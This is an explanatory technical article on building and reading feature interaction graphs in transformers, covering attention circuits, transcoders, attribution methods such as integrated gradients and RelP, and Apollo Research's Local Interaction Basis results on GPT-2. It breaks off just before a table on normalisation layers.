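# Feature interaction graphs in transformers: computing and reading the connections through attention, MLP and normalisation layers

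## Transformer blocks, features, and what the graph shows

A feature interaction graph maps the computation inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Its nodes stand for things the model represents, such as a name or a topic, and its edges measure how strongly one influences another. Researchers draw these graphs in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. The graphs build on the older idea of a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph that contributes to a particular behaviour.

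The example throughout is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used the prompt to show what its graphs capture and leave out.

### One pass through a block

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. For simplicity, the example treats every word as one token. The model then keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from the stream through one linear projection and adds its result back through another.

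The model is a stack of blocks, and each block holds an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). In most current models a normalisation step precedes both. Writing h for the stream as it enters the block, the block computes

h′ = h + Attention(norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(norm(h′))

Both steps add to the stream without overwriting it, so the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers can therefore split a vector into contributions and trace each one to its source. After the last block, an "unembedding" matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In the example, "Sally" has the highest logit.

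Normalisation scales the vector at each position separately to a standard size before a layer reads it. It acts on a copy, so the vector in the residual stream keeps its original length. Elhage and colleagues omit normalisation from their equations because most of the operation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, leaving only a scaling factor that changes with the input.

The MLP also works on one position at a time. It projects the vector h into a larger set of hidden units, called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear function σ to each neuron and projects the result back. The classic form is W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, and many newer models use gated variants. In either form, the MLP at the last "Aunt" has no access to the vector at "Sally".

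Attention is therefore the only part of the block that moves information between positions. Without attention layers, a transformer would have to predict the next token from the current one alone. After "Aunt", it could do no better than predict a name that often follows that word.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with a key, usually divided by a constant, is the attention score for that pair of positions. A softmax function turns the scores into the attention pattern, a set of positive weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by its output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at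 the current position.

Elhage and colleagues separated this procedure into two circuits. The query and key weights form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. These weights enter the score only as a product, so the score for current position i and source position j is xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_Kxⱼ, ignoring the constant. The value and output weights form the OV circuit, which determines what the head moves. It adds W_OW_Vxⱼ, multiplied by the attention weight, to the stream at i. At the last "Aunt", the QK circuit determines whether a head attends to "Sally" or "visiting", and the OV circuit determines which part of that token's vector the head moves.

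The split is useful when we run the model twice, recording every attention pattern on the first run and freezing the patterns at those values on the second. Each head is then a linear map from earlier positions to the current one, so its effects are easy to add up. But because the patterns are fixed, the second run can't be used to explain them.

The two circuits also limit what a single head can express. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK circuit relates "keep" only to the current word, and the OV circuit relates it only to the next word.

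### Features as the units of the graph

The vector at "Sally" carries many pieces of information, so a graph with whole vectors as nodes would explain little. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, or a unit of a trained dictionary, that is meant to represent one concept or function. Its activation measures how strongly it is present. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour associated with the concept. The approach assumes that an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples in which models store information along curved or multi-dimensional structures.

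The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes neurons more natural candidates for features than single coordinates of the residual stream. But researchers found early on that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, so that each neuron takes part in many features.

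A sparse autoencoder (SAE), one of two kinds of trained dictionary, approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few active features. The dictionary usually has many more features than the vector has dimensions. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many features at once.

A transcoder is a sparse replacement for an MLP layer that reads the layer's input and predicts its output, again through a few active features. Each feature reads one direction and writes another, so it describes a step of computation, whereas an SAE feature describes the contents of a vector at one point. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* because an SAE feature typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes tracing through the MLP unwieldy. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder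 (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

The case against neurons has weakened considerably in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features and built a circuit-tracing method on them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases it adds the token "John". Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already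 Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition.

It is less clear how small a neuron graph can be. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons (21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model against 37.9% in the smallest) but more of them in total, about twenty times as many per token in the Gemma family. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that transcoders clearly beat neurons on their measures of reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. The choice between neurons and transcoder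 features therefore remains open, but the definitions of node and edge that follow work for either.

### Nodes, edges and positions

A node is a feature at a particular token position, so a feature active on two tokens gives two nodes. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues also contain nodes for the token embeddings and output logits. Error nodes hold the part of an activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct. They have edges to other nodes but no incoming edges.

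An edge is a directed, signed connection that measures how much the source contributes to the target. In an attribution graph, which describes a single prompt, the edges arriving at a feature add up to that feature's input. A researcher usually starts from a logit and works backwards, but can also start from an intermediate feature. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced edges from both starting points in GPT-2 Small, using SAEs and transcoders together.

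For the example prompt, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has "Sally" features at the token "Sally". At the last "Aunt", it has "say Sally" features, which promote "Sally" as the next token. The "Sally" features have edges to the "say Sally" features and directly to the "Sally" logit.

Those edges cross from one position to another, so attention carried them. Transcoders read and write only within a position, so all influence between features at different positions passes through attention heads (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Between two features at the same position, part of the influence runs directly through the residual stream, and part may run through heads that attend to their own position. The table lists what each part of the block contributes.

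| Part of the block | Positions | In the example | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connection | Stays at one | "Say Sally" raises the "Sally" logit at the last "Aunt" | How much of one feature's output a later feature or logit picks up |
| Normalisation | Stays at one | Rescales everything that a layer reads at the last "Aunt" | How much a contribution counts relative to the rest of the vector |
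| MLP | Stays at one | Information that has arrived at the last "Aunt" activates "say Sally" | Which features combine to produce a new one |
| Attention, OV circuit | Can cross | "Sally" information reaches the last "Aunt" | What moved, and from where |
| Attention, QK circuit | Compares two | A head at the last "Aunt" attends to "Sally" | Why the head looked there |

The MLP's place in the graph depends on the dictionary. In a transcoder graph, features replace the MLP, so its computation is part of the nodes. Kamath and colleagues instead connected SAE features in adjacent layers, and each edge in their graph is the sum of an attention part, an MLP part and a residual part.

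Graphs that freeze attention omit the QK row. For the Aunt Sally prompt, such a graph shows that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier in the text. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this misses the interesting part, namely why the model attended to that token rather than another.

### Direct and indirect influence

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three routes by which one feature can affect another. In the residual-direct route, the source writes to the residual stream and the target reads it there at a later layer. In the attention-direct route, one or more attention heads carry the source's output to the target. In the indirect route, the effect passes through other features on the way. An edge combines the two direct routes, while indirect influence appears only as a path of several edges.

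The example contains both. The "Sally" features have a direct edge to the "Sally" logit, and they also act on it by way of "say Sally". To combine such paths, Ameisen and colleagues make all edge weights non-negative, either by taking absolute values or by setting negative ones to zero, and rescale them so that the inputs of each node add up to one. Calling the resulting matrix A, they compute

B = A + A² + A³ + …

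where A covers paths of one step, A² paths of two steps, and so on. With invented figures: if half of the logit's input comes directly from a "Sally" feature and 30% from "say Sally", which in turn gets 80% of its own input from that same "Sally" feature, the total influence is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74. This is useful for ranking nodes by importance. It does not give the net effect, since a node that pushes the logit up along one path and down along another can still score highly.

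Whether a connection counts as direct also depends on which nodes the graph contains. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders shows a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A graph built from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapses this path into features at layer 1. The CLT graph is much easier to follow, but if the original model reinforces the concept layer by layer, the CLT graph doesn't show this.

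### One prompt or all prompts

An attribution graph describes one run of the model. In their section of a review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare such graphs to "execution traces" rather than general algorithms, because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. The Aunt Sally graph likewise covers one name in one sentence, and more prompts would be needed to test whether the model repeats other names by the same route. Barez and colleagues describe a separate approach that uses a whole dataset of prompts to look for the attention heads and MLP layers that suffice for a given ability. Those circuits cover more cases, but their nodes are much coarser than features.

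A global graph is meant to describe connections between features across all contexts. The most direct way to get one is to compute virtual weights, which are the same on every prompt, by multiplying what one feature writes by what another reads. But millions of features share a stream with far fewer dimensions, so nearly all of them end up connected. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. Some pairs of features with a large virtual weight are never active together, so the connection does not affect the model's behaviour. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer transformer to study such weights individually.

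Averaging over a dataset filters out many of them. Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by the source feature's average activation, counting only the cases in which the target was also active. A variant that gives more weight to strong target activations made many more of the game feature's connections interpretable, but it also ranked some tiny virtual weights highest merely because the two features often occur together. It also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active alongside it, so the average for that pair is close to zero.

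These averages also cover only the residual-direct route. The strength of an attention-direct connection depends on where the heads attend, which changes from prompt to prompt. The edge from "Sally" to "say Sally" at the last "Aunt" is an attention-direct connection, so it appears in the graph for the prompt but would be absent from the averaged one.

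## Measuring the strength of an edge, and a first graph of a whole block

When a target feature is a sum of its sources, each multiplied by a fixed weight, the obvious measure of an edge's strength is the source's activation times its weight. Much of a transformer does not work this way, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function, normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector, and attention weights change with the text. Researchers therefore have to choose a measure of influence, and the common measures give different results even on very small examples.

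### Ablation, gradients and integrated gradients

Let a₁, a₂, … be the activations of the source features, and let F(a) be the activation of the target feature that they produce. Ablation removes one source and records how much the target changes:

ablation effect of source j = F(a) − F(a with aⱼ set to 0)

Besides setting the source to zero, researchers also replace it with its average over a dataset or with its value on a different prompt. Using the value from a different prompt is called activation patching. In the Aunt Sally example, they could replace the activations at "Sally" with those from the same text about an Aunt Mary, and check whether the model now prefers "Mary". Ablation and patching intervene on the model directly, so they involve no approximation, but each source needs its own run.

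Gradient times activation is much cheaper. The gradient ∂F/∂aⱼ is the slope of the target with respect to the source, in other words how fast F changes when aⱼ changes slightly. The measure extrapolates from that slope:

gradient times activation = aⱼ · ∂F/∂aⱼ

One backward pass computes the slopes for every source of a given target. If there is a second prompt, researchers multiply each slope by the difference between the source's activations on the two prompts. This is called attribution patching, and it approximates activation patching. With only one prompt, they can compare against zero, as *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) does for SAE features.

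Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with the average slope along a path. All the sources start at zero and grow together, in proportion, to their actual values:

integrated gradient = aⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂aⱼ dα

Here α runs from 0 to 1 and gives the position of the sources along the path. In practice we average the gradient over a number of steps along the path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to trace a network's output back to its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. The general form can start from any baseline, not only zero.

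In a simple example, a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5, the output is 1.5.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 1.5 | 0.5 | – | 2.0 |
| Gradient times activation | 2 | 0.5 | – | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.2 | 0.3 | – | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, bias as an input | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |

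Without x₁, the neuron's input is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it switches off and ablation assigns x₁ the entire output of 1.5. Without x₂, the output drops to 1, so ablation assigns x₂ 0.5. The two effects add up to 2, which is more than the output, because x₂ only contributes when x₁ pushes the neuron past its threshold, and ablation counts x₂'s contribution of 0.5 in both effects.

The slope at the actual input is 1 for both sources, so gradient times activation gives 2 and 0.5. This ignores the threshold, but integrated gradients account for it. Along the path the neuron receives 2.5α − 1, which is negative until α reaches 0.4, so the slope is 0 for the first 40% of the path and 1 for the remaining 60%. The attributions are therefore 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which add up to the output.

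The last row treats the bias as a third source, with a constant activation of 1 and a weight of −1. The bias now grows along the path with the other sources, so the neuron receives 1.5α, which is positive from the start. The slope is therefore 1 along the whole path, and the attributions become 2, 0.5 and −1. They still add up to 1.5, but the edge from x₁ has grown from 1.2 to 2 even though the neuron computes the same function.

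Ablation and gradients can also miss an influence. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns the input 0, while integrated gradients assign it 1. Ablation works here, but it fails when either of two sources is enough to produce the target's value. If the target is x₁ + x₂ capped at 1, and both sources equal 1, removing either one changes nothing. Ablation and the gradient each assign both sources 0, while integrated gradients assign them 0.5 each.

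Attention has a similar weakness. When one position's score falls, softmax shifts weight to the other positions, and if those carry similar information, the head's output barely changes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this "attention self-repair" and proves that it makes gradients vanish even for attention scores that matter. The paper modifies the softmax gradient to approximate the effect of changing several scores together.

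### The case for integrated gradients, and its limits

Integrated gradients are attractive for graphs because they satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the target's value at the actual input and its value at the baseline. A reader can then say that an edge accounts for a fifth of a feature's activation, whereas shares computed by ablation might add up to 130%.

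Many methods satisfy completeness, so it does not determine the attributions on its own. In the example, we could raise x₁ to 2 first and then x₂ to 0.5. The output would rise by 1 and then by 0.5. In the opposite order, x₂ would contribute nothing and x₁ the full 1.5. The attributions sum to 1.5 either way. Sundararajan and colleagues add three more conditions. The attributions must respect linear combinations of functions, give zero to any variable on which the function does not depend, and be the same for two networks that compute the same function. Using a result from economics about dividing the cost of a project among its participants, they show that only methods based on paths from the starting input to the final one meet all four conditions.

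They choose the straight path because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. The Shapley value from game theory, which averages over all orders, also treats them alike and would give 1.25 and 0.25 in the example. The two methods differ more on the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3, where integrated gradients assign all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, and the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

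A second argument for the straight path applies specifically to hidden layers. *Interpretability*, a blog post by members of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that the vectors inside a network have no obvious set of axes. Suppose we rotate the axes until one of them lies along the current activation vector. All the other coordinates are then zero, so that one axis should receive all the credit. A curved path passes through points where other coordinates are not zero, and can give them credit even though they are zero in the actual activation vector. If we require the method to behave sensibly under such rotations, the straight path is the only option.

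Apollo Research considered two baselines, zero and the average activation over a dataset, and did not find a principled way to choose between them. Attributions across successive layers stop adding up if the baseline is the average, because a layer's output at the average input is usually not its average output. Using zero means also deciding whether the biases should start at zero, and that decision changed the numbers in the last row of the table. One reader replied that the slope near the baseline should not matter and that completeness is not a property worth having. The Apollo researchers answered that attributions need some such bound to mean anything, but did not claim that their method was the correct one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of these methods, similarly concludes that several sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients, which strengthens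 the case for using them, but that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

The name "integrated gradients" also covers more than one procedure. Arora and colleagues list three ways researchers have applied the method to hidden units. Some scale the model's original inputs and follow the effect through the hidden unit, and others scale the hidden unit's activation directly. These variants need not satisfy the original axioms. The problem is smaller when the graph connects one layer to the next, because the earlier layer's activations are then the actual inputs of the function being studied.

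Ablation takes less compute than integrated gradients for a single edge, because it needs one extra run rather than a backward pass for every step along the path. But for two layers with d features each, ablating every connection separately to measure its effect on the loss takes about d² runs, while integrated gradients take about d backward passes per step. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also treats gradient methods as approximations of interventions that take less compute, with integrated gradients being slower but more accurate.

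### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) uses a single backward pass, as attribution patching does, but handles the nonlinear steps differently. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ordinary gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique traces a classifier's output back to its input by redistributing the output score backwards, layer by layer, under rules that aim to keep the total constant.

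Most of the rules for transformers treat part of a computation as fixed. For normalisation, the fixed part is the number the layer divides by. For attention, it is the attention pattern (frozen attention). The activation function GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, computes z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) lies between 0 and 1, and the rule fixes Φ(z) at its observed value.

In the worked example, if GELU replaces ReLU, the neuron's input is still 1.5, Φ(1.5) is about 0.93, and the output is about 1.40. The true slope at this point is about 1.13, which is higher than 0.93 because Φ rises with z. Gradient times activation, with the bias as an input, gives 2.25, 0.56 and −1.13, which add up to 1.69. RelP uses 0.93 as the slope and gives 1.87, 0.47 and −0.93, which add up to 1.40, the actual output.

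Gated MLPs, common in recent models, multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, so gradient times activation counts their product twice. If the two factors are 3 and 4, the product is 12, and the measure assigns 12 to each factor. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such product. Arora and colleagues proved that with this rule, and with normalisation, attention and the activation function fixed as above, the attributions are complete without integration. RelP and integrated gradients are identical on the parts of the model that the rules make fully linear.

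Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how well RelP approximates activation patching. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and the model has to name the recipient. The second prompt in each pair swaps the two names. For each type of component, they computed the correlation between the approximate scores and the effects of activation patching. The table shows results for four of their eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

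| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The gains are largest for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models, where the ordinary gradient was sometimes worthless. For attention outputs, the gradient was already good in most models, and in GPT-2 Small RelP did slightly worse. These runs did not use the rule that freezes the attention pattern. Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, has the lowest RelP correlations throughout, so the near-perfect figures for GPT-2 may not carry over to larger models.

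These scores measure a component's effect on the output. To measure the edge between two neurons, Arora and colleagues multiply the source's activation by the RelP gradient of the target with respect to the source. They then rescale the result by the target's attribution, so that the edge measures how much the source contributes to the output through the target. They also block the gradient at the MLP layers in between, which excludes paths through other neurons.

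They compared the methods on prompts where Llama 3.1 8B has to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions, they ranked the edges by each method and kept only the strongest. With about 100,000 edges, direct RelP edges recovered over 80% of the model's performance. This was more than integrated gradients recovered with the same number of edges, although integrated gradients used ten backward passes and RelP used one. RelP had no advantage over plain attribution patching in a coarser test on Llama 3.1, where the nodes were whole attention heads and MLP layers. The two methods had the same average error over five tasks.

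RelP lacks a property that Sundararajan and colleagues asked for, which is that two networks computing the same function should get the same scores. They showed that layer-wise relevance propagation can violate this. The GELU rule, for example, depends on writing the function as z times Φ(z) and holding Φ(z) fixed, so writing the same function differently can change the scores. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, object that because different propagation rules give different scores, nobody can tell what a score means or which rule is better.

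Their alternative fixes the attention weights and MLP neuron activations at their observed values, then divides each component's credit among the earlier components that contributed to it, without using gradients. But a component can contribute a lot without mattering to the task. In GPT-2 Small, components in the first layer received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use RelP to propose neurons that might matter, then intervene on those neurons to find out. The same caution applies to edges from any of these measures, because a large attribution is a prediction about what an intervention would do.

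### Averaging edges over a dataset

To draw a graph for a whole dataset, researchers must combine the edges from many texts into one number per pair of features. A plain average can hide strong connections. If a source raises a target by 1 on half of the texts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average is zero. The root mean square (RMS) avoids this by squaring each value, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives 1 in this case.

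Squaring also gives more weight to rare but strong interactions. An edge with a strength of 10 on 1% of the texts and 0 on the rest has a plain average of 0.1 but an RMS of 1. This suited the researchers at Apollo Research, who wanted a connection to count even if it made a sizeable difference on only a few texts.

The RMS has no sign, so it does not show whether the source activates the target or suppresses it. It also loses completeness, since the RMS edges into a feature no longer sum to a meaningful total. Apollo Research accepted both drawbacks because it only wanted to measure how strongly features interact, in order to find groups that belong together.

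One reader of the post suggested that graphs of single texts might be more useful, because some patterns occur only in particular cases. Apollo replied that for a single text, the direction that matters is trivially the one in which the activation vector points. Only a set of texts can reveal directions that the network uses repeatedly. This objection applies to researchers still looking for features. Attribution graphs can describe a single prompt because their features come from a dictionary already trained on many texts.

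### How the Local Interaction Basis works

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), a team led by Apollo Research, used these edges to map entire models, including every block of a language model. They looked for a new set of axes for each layer, the Local Interaction Basis (LIB), rather than training a dictionary. Each direction in this basis should matter to later computation and interact with as few others as possible. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions.

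The first of two steps is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The researchers centred the activations of a layer, rotated the axes to line up with these directions, and dropped directions with almost no variance. They then rescaled the rest so that each had the same variance.

PCA only describes how activations vary, and they can vary a lot along a direction that has no effect on later layers. The second step therefore uses the Jacobian, a table of gradients that records how much each feature of the next layer changes when the activations move slightly along each direction of the current layer. The researchers computed a Jacobian for each data point, stacked them into one tall matrix J, and used its right singular vectors as the new axes. These vectors are perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly they affect the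 next layer. The researchers dropped directions with almost no effect and scaled the others by their singular values, so that influential features have larger activations.

To see why this can simplify a graph, suppose the next layer has one feature, equal to z₁ + z₂. In the original axes, it has two incoming edges. The Jacobian is the row (1, 1), and its singular vectors point along z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Only the first affects the feature, so a single edge remains in the new axes. This procedure always gives the sparsest possible connections for one data point, but the researchers call it a guess for a whole dataset and have no proof that it is the best choice there.

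The gradients depend on the next layer's features, so the procedure has to run backwards from the final layer, which uses PCA axes without rescaling. In transformers, the researchers also had to prevent information from bypassing a layer through the residual connection, so they rewrote the model as a plain sequence of steps, each of which passes on both the residual stream and its own results.

Edges came from integrated gradients between adjacent layers of the graph, with biases as constant inputs. In a transformer, the target at position s can depend on the source at several positions t. For a text x, the influence of source feature j on target feature i at position s is

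A(x, s) = Σₜ fⱼ,ₜ(x) · ∫₀¹ ∂Fᵢ,ₛ(αf(x))/∂fⱼ,ₜ dα

where fⱼ,ₜ(x) is the source's activation at position t. The edge is then the RMS over all texts and target positions:

E = √( average over x and s of A(x, s)² )

The formula adds up the influences from source positions before squaring, so a positive influence from one word can still cancel a negative influence from another. The edge also doesn't record the source position, so it can show that one feature affects another through attention, but not whether the information came from the previous word or from the start of the text.

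Two shortcuts reduced the computation. With biases as inputs, a ReLU layer has the same slope along the whole path, as in the last row of the worked example, so one gradient replaces the integral. The researchers used the same shortcut for GELU as an approximation. The second shortcut avoids a separate calculation for every target position by giving each position a random plus or minus sign, adding the results and squaring the total. On average the cross terms cancel, leaving the sum of squares in the formula. Even so, the second step for GPT-2 Small took around 24 GPU-hours on about half a million tokens.

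To test whether the connections were sparse, the researchers cut edges and measured how much the model's performance fell. To cut the edge from feature j to feature i, they computed the next layer with j set to zero and kept only the value of i from that run. All the other features kept their values from a normal run, and the combined vector continued through the rest of the model. They cut the smallest edges first and continued while accuracy or loss stayed within a set limit. The number of edges left depends on the ranking as well as on the model, because an important edge that is ranked too low will be cut too early.

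### Two small models

The first test was a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, returning the remainder after division by 113. Models solve this task with waves of particular frequencies, so the researchers could check features against a known algorithm. They trained five versions from different random starting points. In the residual stream between attention and the MLP, they counted 14 PCA features that seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with 3 LIB features. LIB also needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five versions, but across the MLP in only three. Its features were no better than PCA's at isolating single frequencies. After the researchers tuned an automatic search for modules, it separated the main frequencies fairly well in the clearest of the five models but did not work reliably in the others.

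LIB did better on an image classifier with two hidden layers of 60 neurons each, trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset of animals and vehicles. Twenty-five edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, and PCA always needed more. In each layer, LIB also found a single direction that carried almost all of the distinction between animals and vehicles, while PCA spread it over several directions. In the final layer, LIB's direction alone separated animals from vehicles nearly as well as the whole model.

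The label "animal" or "vehicle" explained only 54% of the variation along that direction. To test whether the rest carried other important information, the researchers set the feature for each image to the average value for that image's correct category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is unsurprising, since the correction supplies part of the answer, but removing important information would probably have lowered accuracy.

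### One block of GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks and a residual stream with 768 dimensions. The researchers published a graph of block 6 as a representative example. The graph has six sets of edges between successive layers of features. One set crosses the attention layer, one crosses the MLP, and the other four belong to the two normalisation steps, each of which the researchers split in two.

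The four normalisation sets were easy to read because most features connected only to themselves. The exception was a feature for the variance of the vector, which normalisation uses to rescale everything else (the next section gives the algebra). This feature had connections to and from all the others. Its strongest input was a feature that marks the first position in the text, where GPT-2's activation vectors are unusually large.

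Token position also dominated the attention edges. It explained about 97% of the variation in the first four LIB features in the block. One marked the first position, one grew steadily along the text, and two rose and fell in waves. The first two connected strongly to most of the attention layer's output features. The researchers expected this, since attention often depends on token position.

Beyond that, they could make little sense of the graph. The remaining attention and MLP edges were too dense to follow by hand, and most of the features had no clear meaning. One feature responded most strongly to the beginnings of surnames and brand names, such as "Ted Nugent" and "Tupperware", but also to text that did not fit this pattern. Another feature's strongest examples were mostly the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain why other texts activated it moderately.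 PCA features were about equally hard to interpret.

In the edge-cutting test, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the edges across the attention and MLP layers while the model's loss rose by less than 0.1. They describe this as a relatively large increase, chosen only to compare the two bases. A single layer with 768 features on either side has about 590,000 possible edges, so keeping 5 to 20% of them would still leave between 29,000 and 118,000.

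LIB allowed slightly more edges to be removed than PCA in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy. It beat PCA more consistently on TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model trained on children's stories, for which the researchers could use more data relative to its size. They did not repeat the GPT-2 test with more data because even an improvement from 80% to 90% of edges removed would not have made the graph readable. They found no modules in either language model. Apollo Research called the work "mostly a negative result" in a summary also titled *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024).

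### Why the graph was too dense

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their main assumption was wrong for language models. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis holds, no choice of 768 axes can give each feature its own. Every axis then mixes several features and inherits all their connections. Apollo Research had deliberately left superposition out, partly to start from the simplest version of the theory and partly to try something different from the rest of the field. Its researchers proposed extending the method to bases with more features than dimensions. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but the explanation is consistent with the method working best on small networks with simple tasks.

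Later results on neurons suggest that the location of the nodes mattered as well. The GPT-2 graph has nodes before and after the MLP, so everything the MLP's neurons do is hidden inside one set of edges. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons inside the MLP were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. They attribute the difference to the nonlinear function, which acts on individual neurons but not on individual output coordinates.

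This partly fits the original diagnosis, since the MLP has more neurons than the stream has dimensions. But Arora and colleagues looked for circuits behind one behaviour at a time, whereas the GPT-2 graph had to include every connection the model uses on any kind of text. A graph of that scope could be far too dense to read even with well-chosen features.

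## Edges through normalisation layers

In its usual form, a normalisation layer connects every input feature to every output feature. Most models have two of these layers in each block and one more before the unembedding, so any interaction graph needs a way to handle them. The normalisation edges in the graph of GPT-2's block 6 were easy to read only because Bushnaq and colleagues had rewritten the layer before drawing the graph.

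### Why every input affects every output

Most transformers use one of two kinds of normalisation. For a vector x with d entries, LayerNorm computes

yᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ)/σ + βᵢ

where μ is the mean of the entries, σ is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned weights and biases. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the bias:

yᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ/s, with s = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

In practice, both add a tiny constant under the square root to prevent division by zero.

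Subtracting the mean is linear, and γ and β rescale and shift each entry separately. Researchers fold these steps into the neighbouring weights, which leaves only the division.

For example, RMSNorm with all weights equal to 1 divides the input (3, 1, −1, −3) by √5, or about 2.236, because the squares of the entries average 5. The table shows what happens when the first entry rises to 30. The last row keeps the old denominator, as attribution graphs do.

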